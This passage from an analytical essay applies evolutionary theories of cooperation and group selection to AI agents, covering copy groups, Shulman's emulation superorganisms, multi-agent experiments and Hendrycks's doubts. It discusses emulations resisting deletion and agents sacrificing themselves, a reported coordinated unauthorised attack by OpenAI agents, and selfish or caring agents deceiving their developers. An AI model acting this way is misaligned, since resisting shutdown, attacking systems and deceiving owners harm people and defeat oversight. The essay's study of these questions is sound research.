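The equivalence does not settle which conditions sustain cooperation. In theory, repeated encounters can sustain it without competition between groups, as tit-for-tat shows. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither repetition nor group competition is reliable alone, but that they work well together.

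The simulated agents lived in groups of 24. In each encounter, one agent could give its partner any part of its resources, and the partner could then give something back. The model doubled every gift. A strategy consisted of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. This allows more possibilities than a game in which agents can only help or refuse.

With 100 encounters per pair and no group competition, cooperation often spread but never lasted:

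1. Agents that start generously and answer each gift with a larger one become common.
2. Everyone is soon giving nearly as much as possible, so it hardly matters exactly how an agent would answer a smaller gift, and these rules drift at random.
3. The drift lets in "ambiguous" agents, which give more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one.
4. Agents that always give back less than they received replace the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapses.

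Raising the number of encounters to 1,000 made almost no difference. Cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues excluded ambiguous strategies, and they see no biological reason to exclude them. The failure of cooperation when these strategies are allowed resembles the drift that undermines tit-for-tat, and García and van Veelen's argument would predict it.

Competition between groups did little better alone. In this scenario, agents met each partner only once, and richer groups were more likely to beat poorer ones. Cooperation inside groups evolved only when three conditions held together:

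- Only eight of the 24 members moved to another group in each generation, not 16.
- Even small differences in wealth had a strong effect on which group won.
- Members moved before they played, not afterwards, so the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it competed.

Cooperative groups can lose their advantage if they mostly compete with their own descendants, which are just as cooperative. The number of conflicts between groups is therefore a poor measure of how strong group selection is, unless we also know which groups fought and which won.

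When the simulation combined repetition with group competition, cooperation evolved under a much wider range of conditions, including some in which neither mechanism had worked alone. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. This was enough because repetition already made cooperation worthwhile among cooperators, so group competition only had to stop drift from destroying it, not sustain one-off sacrifices.

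Agents in this combined scenario were generous to members of their own group and stingy with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka people of Papua New Guinea, using a similar game played only once. First movers gave more to partners from their own group. Second movers tended to return more than they had received from a member of their own group, but less than they had received from an outsider.

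The match supports the combined explanation only indirectly. The pattern might also come from present-day customs or experience with neighbours, and the experiment involved only two groups. The model leaves out reputation and the choice of partners, which might protect cooperation without group competition. The model's most useful lesson for AI agents may be that repeated dealings do not guarantee cooperation, even among agents that remember each other's last move.

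### Groups with different customs

In cultural group selection, learned customs spread because groups that have them grow, defeat other groups or attract imitators. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* notes that researchers such as Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich have used this idea to explain the cooperative norms of large human societies.

Learning can keep groups more distinct from each other than genes can. An animal that joins a new group brings its genes with it, whereas a person who moves may adopt the local customs, especially if neighbours punish those who don't. A successful custom can also spread by imitation without any group dying out. AI agents can adopt local rules even faster, since a new agent may receive the same prompt as the rest of its team.

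But selection between cultures doesn't have to produce kind customs, and some customs that might help a group exist for other reasons. Tooby gives the example of the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who proposed that warfare and male supremacy evolved through competition between cultures as a form of population control. Harris's proposal repeats Wynne-Edwards's mistake if it only names a benefit to the group and doesn't explain why individuals follow these customs.

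### When group selection is needed

These results suggest a test of whether a cooperative disposition needs group selection. Because the kin and group methods can describe the same change, group selection is "needed" here if the disposition can spread only when its benefits go mainly to agents that share it.

1. **Does the behaviour pay the agent itself?** The calculation should cover the agent's whole time in service and include returned favours, reputation and its own share of any public good. If the agent comes out ahead, individual-level selection is enough.
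2. **If it does not pay, is *r* greater than *c*/*b*?** If not, the behaviour will decline however much it helps the group.
3. **Will the groups stay different?** Migration and free riders reduce *r* over time, so new groups of similar agents must keep forming.
4. **Do the more cooperative groups actually win?** They must keep their gains, compete with less cooperative groups and have a better chance of growing or being copied because of those gains.

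Accurate descriptions of goods usually need no group selection, because they win the seller repeat business. The shared list of unreliable sellers does need it, because contributors lose by adding to it. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, contributors increase only if *r* exceeds one-third, and random groups of 100 give an *r* of only 0.01. If half the groups had 79 contributors and the others had 21, *r* would be just high enough for contributors to increase in the next generation. Free riders would still do better than contributors inside every group, so the increase would last only if contributors kept ending up in the same groups.

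## Copies, teams and firms as groups of AI agents

Contributors would keep ending up in the same groups if every group consisted of copies of one agent. Few animals live in such groups, but they are easy to create with AI agents. A company that wants a hundred customer-service agents can start a hundred instances of one model with the same prompt. These instances form a copy group, a set of agents copied from one original.

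### Relatedness between copies

Suppose half the firms in a market run only helpers, the other half run only non-helpers, and agents help only their colleagues. All help then goes to helpers. Relatedness is 1, so Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, becomes *b* > *c*, and helping spreads whenever the recipient's gain, *b*, exceeds the helper's loss, *c*. No firm contains both types, so non-helpers can't spread at the expense of helpers within a firm. The within-group part of the Price equation is therefore zero, and all selection acts between groups.

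Even complete self-sacrifice can spread under these conditions. If an agent shuts itself down to free the computing power that two of its copies need to keep running, the group loses one helper and saves two.

But high relatedness doesn't make agents cooperative. Copies of a non-helper are just as closely related, and they don't help each other. Relatedness only affects which disposition spreads when groups with different dispositions compete. If every firm used the same model and prompt, the firms would not differ, so selection among them could not favor one disposition over another.

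Competition between copy groups may also select among prompts while hardly affecting the weights. If two rival retailers rent the same model and one takes all the other's customers, the winner's prompt spreads, but the same weights still serve all the customers.

### How copies come to differ

Copies of one model can acquire different dispositions through their prompts, what they store in memory, or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Prompts alone were enough in Pilgrim and colleagues' market and in Willis and colleagues' simulation of 512 users.

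A simple calculation shows how much such differences matter. Let half the firms start with helpers and half with non-helpers, and let a share *e* of the agents in every firm then switch to the opposite disposition. In large firms, relatedness falls to

*r* = (1 − 2*e*)².

| Share of agents that switch | Relatedness | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **5%** | 0.81 | 1.23 |
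| **10%** | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| **20%** | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| **30%** | 0.16 | 6.25 |

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the overall share of helpers grows as long as no more than about 21 per cent of agents have switched. But the share of free riders inside each firm grows from the first switch onwards, as it does in any mixed group.

Owners can prevent selection inside the group by controlling what they copy. Suppose an agent has a bad experience with a colleague, records it in memory and stops helping. If the owner makes next month's agents from the original model and prompt, the change disappears with the agent. If the owner instead copies the most profitable agents together with their memories, the agent that stopped helping leaves more copies than its colleagues, and selection begins.

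### Shulman's superorganisms

Resetting copies to a saved original is central to an argument by Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Whole brain emulations are hypothetical programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Shulman argued that competition among them would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His argument has five steps:

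1. **Deleting copies raises output.** An owner could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways and keep only the best.
2. **Self-concerned emulations would resist.** An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion, while a member of a superorganism would accept it.
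3. **Some emulations would be willing.** In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might not mind deletion if a recent copy remained. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do, and training could strengthen this willingness.
4. **Competition would spread the willing ones.** Owners would keep making copies until an emulation earned only enough to rent its hardware. If that rent is 100 units a month and the members of a superorganism earn 110 each, the superorganism can outbid everyone else for the hardware.
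5. **National laws would not stop this.** Economies run by emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon outgrow one that banned them.

Shulman adds that an unusually productive emulation that copied itself freely would drive down the price of its own work. The members of a superorganism could instead agree to make fewer copies and spend the profits on research, without needing courts to enforce the agreement.

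Superorganisms would also be formidable in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death if their side attacked. A superorganism could attack, use what it conquered to rebuild its hardware, and replace its lost members with copies.

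He expects superorganisms to predominate unless a singleton brings this competition under control. Superorganisms might also make a singleton easier to create. For example, two superorganisms that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, and regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

Today's AI agents fit the first step better than the second and third. An owner can start an instance of a language model for a single task and end it afterwards, whatever its dispositions. Selection for willingness to be deleted would matter only if some agents could resist deletion. Selection for other sacrifices, such as passing a promising task to a copy in a better position to do it, could start sooner.

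### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman had used, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that copies of one highly trained emulation would probably do most of the work in some range of tasks, and that these copies would coordinate somewhat more easily. But he saw no reason to expect this to lead to much more coordination on a larger scale.

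Hanson points out that values tend to be more alike within one animal's brain than within its family, and more alike within a team than within a nation. He suspects this is because keeping values the same takes a lot of effort. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change as they do, and the differences then have to be detected and removed. Agents with identical values can also still coordinate badly. Even if sharing values is worth the effort, it might only make groups somewhat larger than they are now.

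He also thinks that constant resetting would slow innovation. If one copy becomes an excellent accountant and another an excellent engineer, there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A superorganism that resets all its copies to one version would have to choose the version that does best on average, which may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist.

Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade can achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to protect themselves against theft and enslavement by copies of other emulations. Extending those rights to dealings between copies of the same emulation would cost little more.

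If contracts can do this, much of the cooperation that Shulman attributes to superorganisms would not need group selection, because each copy would benefit from keeping the agreement. Contracts work less well for help that nobody can specify in advance or check afterwards, so copies with shared values would still have an advantage there.

The argument about innovation is weaker for language models than for emulations, because an owner can keep the weights fixed and adapt only the prompt and memory to each job. But if the owner copies the adapted agents, the differences in disposition return. Owners therefore have to trade specialisation against uniformity, and their choice will affect how much selection acts within their groups.

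### Experiments that select whole groups

Researchers have tested group selection on artificial agents by scoring groups instead of individuals. An early example is Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error, five to a game, in two games about picking apples:

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing.
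- In Harvest, apples grow back only where others remain nearby, so players who pick quickly ruin the orchard for everyone.

Each apple was worth 1 point. Players could also give up 1 point to take 50 from another player, which allowed them to punish free riders.

Most of the agents had two parts. The policy network chose actions and learned during play. The reward network, which stayed fixed during a game but evolved over many games, added an extra reward to the player's own points:

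total reward = own points + *u*(recent points of all five players).

The function *u* determined how an agent's learning responded to the success of others. Depending on how *u* evolved, the agent might learn to help other players, ignore them or hold them back. The table summarises the group scores.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **No reward networks** | About 0 | About 400 |
| **Separate reward networks, random partners** | No better | Moderately better |
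| **Separate reward networks, similar partners** | Very high | Very high |
| **One shared reward network, random partners** | About as high | About as high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest when everyone picks as fast as possible. "Similar partners" means the program grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. This grouping helped only when the agents also had reward networks.

In the last arrangement, all five players in a game had identical reward networks but different policy networks. Selection favoured reward networks whose groups scored well in total, and policy networks whose own players scored well. Making one player more selfish than its partners therefore gave a reward network no advantage, because the partners all had the same one. In effect, the reward networks formed a copy group with a relatedness of 1, while selection still acted individually on the rest of each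 agent.

The two games led to different reward networks. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to value other players' rewards. Harvest seemed to require a more complicated network, perhaps to keep others from picking too much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is not a typical case of multilevel selection, because policy networks keep switching between reward networks. They also gave every agent perfect information about the others' rewards, which real agents would rarely have.

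*Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) compared groups of four copies of one agent with groups of four agents drawn at random from a population of 100. The agents in each group collected food in a small room for 100 steps, and could signal to one another and give food away. Every member of a group received the same score, which depended on the mean, highest or lowest amount of food its members held at the end.

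These rules can favour different groups. Suppose each member of one group holds 10 units, while the members of another hold 25, 10, 5 and 4. The second group wins on the mean, by 11 to 10, and on the highest amount, by 25 to 10, but the first wins on the lowest amount, by 10 to 4.

After 50,000 generations, groups of copies scored by their mean or their weakest member collected the most food. The amounts collected under these two rules did not differ statistically significantly, but scoring by the weakest member gave much more equal shares. A second task, in which agents had to cross an intersection, also favoured scoring by the weakest member.

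Useful traits are easier to select for in groups of copies, even though everyone in a group gets the same score. Under the mean rule, if one agent in a mixed group of four collects 4 extra units, its score rises by only 1. If a mutation leads each of four copies to collect 4 extra units, their score rises by 4.

When Schossau and colleagues scored groups by their best member, one agent ended up with most of the food. The others may have kept out of its way or handed over what they had collected. This resembles Shulman's superorganism, in which it doesn't matter which member gains as long as the group does. Competition between groups of copies can produce equal shares or extreme inequality, depending on what makes a group win.

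Both experiments are breeder scenarios, because people decided which groups counted and how to score them. They show that developers could select for cooperation this way if they wanted to, but they give little evidence that an open market would, because customers may choose a firm for its best agent, its average agent or just its price.

### Rival teams of language models

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether rivalry makes language models more cooperative, as Efferson and colleagues' theory predicts for humans. Six agents based on the same model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts called the two choices "action_a" and "action_b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the agents.

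Tonini and Galke tested three small open models under three conditions, running each condition five times per model. In the first, every agent played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three, played only members of the other team and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, they played everyone and tried to do well both personally and as a team. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

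| | Qwen3 | Phi4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No teams** | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| **Teams, outsiders only** | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| **Teams, everyone** | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the third condition. They also cooperated more in the first round of a match there (39 and 43 per cent of the time), even though they did not yet know whom they were playing. Cogito cooperated most when it met only outsiders. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect that its cooperation reflected habit more than strategy.

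The instructions could explain much of the rise. Two teammates who both cooperate earn 6 points together, against 5 if only one cooperates and 2 if neither does, so an agent that wants a high team score has good reason to cooperate with teammates. Six of the 15 matches in the third condition were between teammates, while the second condition had no such matches, so the average could rise even if agents treated outsiders as before. Tonini and Galke attribute the rise mainly to matches within teams. Hiding the opponent's identity doesn't remove the problem, since two of each agent's five opponents were teammates.

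The second condition also differs from the theory's version of group competition in that outsiders could play each other for many rounds, whereas in the theory agents meet each partner only once. More importantly for group selection, no team left copies and no agent inherited anything. The experiment shows that agents respond to team membership, but not that competition between teams would make cooperative agents more common.

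Survival pressure can also make language models less cooperative. *The Energy Society* (2026) contrasts Tonini and Galke's result with a study by Ma and colleagues, in which such pressure made debating agents compete too hard and do worse at the task. The effect may depend on whether an agent survives by beating the other agents or by helping them.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) varied which agents were compared with each other to decide which to copy. Language models played a game in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. When selection compared agents only with others in their own group, it favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. With a 90 per cent risk, groups selected in this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the models were chosen at random. In populations of more than seven or eight agents, selection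 instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

In a larger population, an agent that outperforms others in its group by contributing less also has to compete with agents from groups that did better. A firm that ranks its agents only against their own teammates could therefore select for free riders without meaning to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, different models won when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate, so the ranking of models deserves little weight.

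The environment also affects which groups succeed. Gupta and colleagues compared simulated groups of altruists, selfish agents and an equal mix of the two, running each 100 times. Groups of altruists survived longest when resources were scarce, but groups with selfish members did better when resources were plentiful. If firms behaved similarly, booms and recessions could favour different agents.

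Copies of an agent can also coordinate without any such competition, and so without group selection. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the research organisation METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

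### Firms that could reproduce

Firms compete and differ from one another, but they rarely reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the effort of training people and transferring a firm's structure. AI agents could make both much easier. An owner could copy the agents, along with what they had learned about the business, and hire people for the remaining jobs. The new firm would resemble its parent and, if it did well, could be copied in turn.

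Firms would then meet Lewontin's conditions much more fully than they do now, but that alone would not protect the helpers inside them. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, if 12 firms each have 1,000 agents that reproduce separately, and no agents move between firms, selection favours a single altruist only if others gain more than 101 times what it loses by helping. Copying all of a firm's agents from one master version would avoid this competition between helpers and non-helpers inside the firm.

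Biologists call it a "major evolutionary transition in individuality" when things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, single cells gave rise to animals, and some insects came to live in colonies with sterile workers. In fraternal transitions, the parts are relatives, like the cells of a body. In egalitarian transitions, they come from different lineages, like the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell. A group of identical AI agents would be closer to the fraternal kind, and a partnership of humans and AI to the egalitarian kind.

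Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that a human and an AI system could together become a unit of selection if children inherited the ways in which their parents and the parents' AI systems affected each other's success. Human reproduction already makes children resemble their parents. Copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough to create a similar resemblance between their AI systems.

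The biologist Paul Rainey developed the idea with Michael Hochberg in 2025. They point to early signs such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and people's growing dependence on it for memory and decisions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). In one possible future, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". Rainey and Hochberg stress that it is hard to predict whether the result would be beneficial.

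Dependence alone is not enough for a transition. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes:

- **AI that lasts but does not reproduce.** Developers retrain and update a system that affects how people live and which of them have children. This changes the selection acting on humans, but the partnership itself has no offspring.
- **AI that reproduces independently.** Humans form lasting partnerships with evolving AI lineages, much as different species do. Either side may exploit the other, so the partnership needs ways to punish cheating or choose better partners.
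- **AI that parents pass on.** Children reliably receive AI systems derived from those of their parents, so that human and AI together form a line of descent.

Current language models mostly fit the first route. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and Schönfeldt's results are theoretical and preliminary. Selection among families that pass on their AI systems would also be slow, since four human generations of about 25 years each take a century. A successful firm might be copied many times in that period, so selection among firms seems likely to produce noticeable changes much sooner.

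A firm could also become a unit of selection without having a mind of its own. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a partnership with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to count as a cognitive individual. For example, firms that treat customers well might spread even if nothing in them wants to treat customers well.

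The people inside such a firm would not necessarily benefit from its success either. In past evolutionary transitions, the parts lost much of their independence. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, even though they created AI. Firms built around AI systems might hire and keep people according to how well they follow the system's routines, and those firms could spread even if their employees were worse off.

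## Whether selection for cooperation produces compassion

The agents in a successful firm may cooperate perfectly with one another while the firm treats everybody else badly. Selection for cooperation could therefore produce agents that have no compassion for outsiders or the powerless. It could also produce agents that help others only while it is advantageous, rather than out of compassion.

### Why cooperation might not reach humans

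Hendrycks thinks AI agents could well come to cooperate with each other, but he doubts that humans would benefit. He reviews the mechanisms behind human and animal altruism and concludes that several might even turn AI agents against people.

Reciprocity gives an AI agent a reason to cooperate with humans only as long as they have something to offer. Hendrycks points out that people cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and that a far more capable AI might see as little to gain from people. In a repeated donation game where an agent gives up 1 unit at each meeting and a human gives back *h* units, cooperation benefits the agent when *w*, the probability of another meeting, is greater than 1/*h*. If that probability is 90 per cent, *h* must be above 1.11. If other AI agents take over the work people used to do, *h* may fall below 1, and cooperation would then not benefit the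 agent even if another meeting were certain. Reputation could still protect humans, but only if the agent's other partners care how it treats humans.

Kin selection fails to produce compassion for humans for a different reason. Keeping humans alive does nothing to spread an agent's weights or prompts, so *r*, the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule, is about zero. The rule multiplies the benefit to the human by *r*, so even a large benefit counts for almost nothing. Among copies of one model, *r* is close to 1, so Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AI agents nepotistic. He adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want to be treated as cows are.

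Group selection would favour groups that include humans only if the humans made those groups stronger. Otherwise, groups of only AI agents would win. Competition between groups can also worsen relations between them. Chimpanzees, for example, often help members of their own troop and attack members of other troops without mercy.

Hendrycks doubts that anyone should rely on more intelligent agents to reason their way to kindness, much as the philosopher Peter Singer thinks people have gradually widened the circle of those they care about. He argues that this would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems that know them will act on them. An AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might care about a very wide range of beings and still conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with AI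 systems that experience pleasure more efficiently.

Hendrycks is more hopeful about training incentives, an artificial conscience and institutions that restrain selfish agents. Someone has to set these up, which fits the rest of his argument. His case against the natural mechanisms is convincing for a future in which people neither contribute much nor decide which agents to copy. While people still make that decision, though, treating them well can benefit an agent directly, even if none of the natural mechanisms applies to humans.

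### Altruism and hostility to outsiders

Altruism inside a group and hostility outside it, which occur together in Hendrycks's chimpanzees, may depend on each other. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, built a model in which they do. It represents early human foragers in 20 groups, with 26 members of each generation per group. Each individual is either altruistic or not, and either "parochial" (hostile to other groups) or tolerant.

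Altruists each contribute 0.01 to a public good worth 0.02, which their whole group shares. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member also gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group. The table gives the payoffs from a peaceful meeting if half of an individual's own group is altruistic and everyone in the other group is tolerant.

| | Contributes to own group | Gains from outsiders | Payoff |
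|---|---|---|---|
| **Parochial altruist** | Yes | No | 0 |
| **Tolerant altruist** | Yes | Yes | 0.026 |
| **Parochial non-altruist** | No | No | 0.010 |
| **Tolerant non-altruist** | No | Yes | 0.036 |

In peacetime, then, both altruism and parochialism are costly, and parochial altruists do worst of all. War changes this in the following way:

1. A meeting turns hostile with a probability of 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If half of each group is tolerant, that is 75 per cent.
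2. Only parochial altruists fight, since non-altruists will not risk their lives for the group. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. With 70 per cent in one group and 50 in the other, it is 20 per cent, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
3. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the group with more fighters wins, the losers also lose a share of their survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference, or half of them in this example. Otherwise the war is a draw.
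4. Children of the winners replace the dead on both sides.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most individuals were tolerant non-altruists, 4 per cent were parochial altruists, and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, about 5,000 years.

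Fighters would usually have left more offspring by switching to another type, even allowing for their group's better chance of victory. They spread because most wars were between groups with many fighters and groups with few. When the group with many fighters won, most of those who benefited were other fighters.

Tolerant altruists, the type closest to compassion, were rare in both states. Most individuals who got on with outsiders did nothing for their own group, and most who made sacrifices for their group fought outsiders. In this model, selection can produce peace or self-sacrifice but does not easily produce both.

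The result depends on groups being able to gain from war. Choi and Bowles also made it hard for altruism to spread, because a group could grow only by conquest and not by being more productive. In a market where courts stop firms from destroying each other, and good service attracts customers, parochial agents might miss out on trade. However, parochial altruism became more common in the model when groups were smaller or fewer individuals moved between them, and groups of identical agents that never change firms are an extreme case of such separation. Choi and Bowles stress that they have no evidence for the genes they imagined, and that teaching and experience can override human parochialism. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) links this kind of favouritism in AI agents to stakes, observed norms and reputation.

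Hendrycks summarised his argument in a forum post, *AI and Evolution*, in March 2023, and one reader replied that he underrates group selection. Altruists can do well if they recognise each other and keep free riders out, and AI agents might do this reliably by inspecting each other's source code. Free riders would also seldom arise inside the group. A human altruist's child may turn out selfish, but an AI agent that creates others has good reason to make sure they share its goals.

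This is a good argument that groups of altruistic agents could last, but it only concerns altruism towards other members. The main doubt was whether their altruism would extend to outsiders. In Choi and Bowles's model, the altruists who lasted were those who fought wars against other groups.

### Kindness as a by-product

People sometimes care for outsiders, so an account in which they help only where helping is useful must be incomplete. A possible explanation, from the philosopher Richard Joyce, is that evolution shapes psychological mechanisms, and not everything a mechanism produces has to be useful. David Schneider-Joseph applied this to Hendrycks's argument. Altruism that AI agents learn towards humans while humans are useful might persist after they stop being useful. Altruism that agents learn towards each other might also be broad enough to cover humans, as human sympathy sometimes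 covers animals that will never give anything in return.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* suggests how broad concern for others could have evolved. If early humans rarely had the chance to waste help on outsiders, a simple concern for anyone in need may have been more efficient than a more selective one. The same concern might then lead their descendants to send money to UNICEF for children in Darfur whom they will never meet.

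Suppose that helping uses 1 unit of an agent's resources, that a share *y* of those in need can never return the help, and that identifying them takes *d* units per encounter. An agent that helps everyone wastes an average of *y* units per encounter, while one that checks uses *d* units on checking. Broad concern therefore does better if *y* < *d*. A forager who met such individuals in 1 per cent of encounters, and for whom checking took 0.05 units, would do better to help everyone. An online agent might meet them half the time and be able to look up their records for 0.001 units, so selection would favour checking.

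*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a related doubt. It describes human kindness as a shortcut that evolution took when people could not yet work out by explicit reasoning when to help, so friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill. A mind that could reason this way from the start might never need the shortcut.

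Language models, however, learned from human writing, which contains a great deal of kindness towards strangers, so they may have acquired concern for outsiders without the evolutionary history that produced it as a by-product in humans. If that concern made agents slower or more expensive, it could disappear under selection, as accuracy did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

### Are kind values compressed rules?

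An agent that helps everyone may do so only because it expects to gain. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave an unusually hopeful response to the fear that competition among huge numbers of AI agents would destroy every value except success at spreading. He argued that humans also evolved under severe competition and ended up with love, friendship and a sense of justice.

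In his view, these values exist because cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. Affection helps people find allies, anger leads them to punish cheats even when it would be easier not to, and envy works against large gaps in power. Societies turn these drives into ideas like duty and charity that they can teach to each new generation. Theft, for example, usually brings retaliation, but nobody has time to work out the consequences in every case, so people learn the rule "do not steal" and treat theft as wrong.

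AI agents might develop similar values, but Millidge thinks six conditions would have to be met. The last column is based partly on his doubts and partly on the experiments and models described earlier.

| Condition | Why it matters | Do AI agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly equal power** | Others can join forces against a bully | Often among similar models, less so between strong AI and humans |
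| **Gains from cooperation** | Both sides can come out ahead | Usually in trade, but not if agents have directly opposed goals |
| **A threat of cheating** | Many values exist to prevent it | Yes, unless agents can reliably read each other's intentions |
| **Memory and reputation** | Past behaviour affects future treatment | Easily, if agents keep stable identities |
| **Communication** | Agents can make and coordinate agreements | Yes, and potentially much faster than humans |
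| **Limited computation** | Calculating every case costs too much | At present, but perhaps not for long |

Agents need not be exactly equal in power to restrain one another. Millidge distinguishes an agent that is stronger than any other from one that is stronger than all the others together. If one agent has a strength of 5 and ten others have 1 each, the ten can restrain it by acting together. But humans would gain from such a coalition only if its members wanted to include them, and ten AI agents that could win without human help would not need to consult people about the terms.

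In this theory, better monitoring makes cooperation easier, but if agents could read each other's minds well enough to make cheating impossible, they would no longer need a sense of honour or a dislike of cheats. Millidge accepts that many human values would then disappear and thinks this might even be good. It would be good if the aim is cooperative behaviour, but it would remove one reason to expect competition to produce compassion.

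Limited computation matters most for an agent's motive to cooperate, because an agent that can easily work out the best moment to cheat has no use for a rule against cheating. Some evidence suggests that reasoning pushes language models toward this kind of calculation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that reason at length before answering with models that do not, in six games about cooperation and punishment. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference in public goods games where agents could join an institution that punished free riders. Reasoning models free rode much more often than traditional models, which hardly ever did, and were less willing to join the institution.

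The pattern has exceptions. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini put their own interests first by default, but so did Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, consistently put the group's interest first, even when this left it worse off. The self-interested models became much more altruistic once they could read about social norms on a shared message board. The effect of extra reasoning therefore seems to depend on a model's training and surroundings as well. These were models from 2025, and none of the three studies selected among agents, so the results don't show how competition would change the models' behavior.

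### Cooperation without caring

Readers of Millidge's talk objected that it confuses means with ends. A rule such as "keep your allies happy" is only a means to something else, unlike affection for a friend. People often drop such rules, and they don't need to be especially clever to do so. A child who relies on his parents for lifts stops asking when he learns to drive. If AI agents cooperate only because of rules like this, they will abandon their partners once the rules stop being useful, though perhaps a little later than an agent that calculates the benefit in every case.

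On this view, agents do not become compassionate when calculated cooperation becomes a habit, because the habit is still a means to an end. It could become more than a means if agents came to value the behaviour itself, as presumably happened with human affection. Selection would then have to favour agents that really care over agents that cooperate strategically.

The reader who defended group selection against Hendrycks gave one reason why selection for cooperation might produce compassion. People are more likely to keep and copy AI agents that seem to care about human welfare, so caring could raise an agent's fitness. A selfish agent could fake concern, but it would need patience, an understanding of its situation and skill at deceiving people. Developers might catch selfish agents before they became that capable. This assumes developers can recognise them at that stage. The judges in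 Harris's model could not, and they rewarded programs for misleading them.

A capable selfish agent also has an apparent advantage. Like David Hume's "sensible knave", it can be honest when honesty benefits it and cheat when it would get away with it. The same reader answered that a caring agent isn't bound to be honest either. It might, for example, deceive its owners to stop a selfish agent from seizing power. This flexibility keeps the caring agent competitive but makes it less predictable, and partners may not want an agent that will deceive them for what it considers a good cause.

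The economist Robert Frank argued that being predictable can be more useful than keeping every option open. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper has second thoughts and would let his victim go if she promised not to testify against him. She would promise, but both know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep her word. If she could show that her conscience would not let her break a promise, she would be safe.

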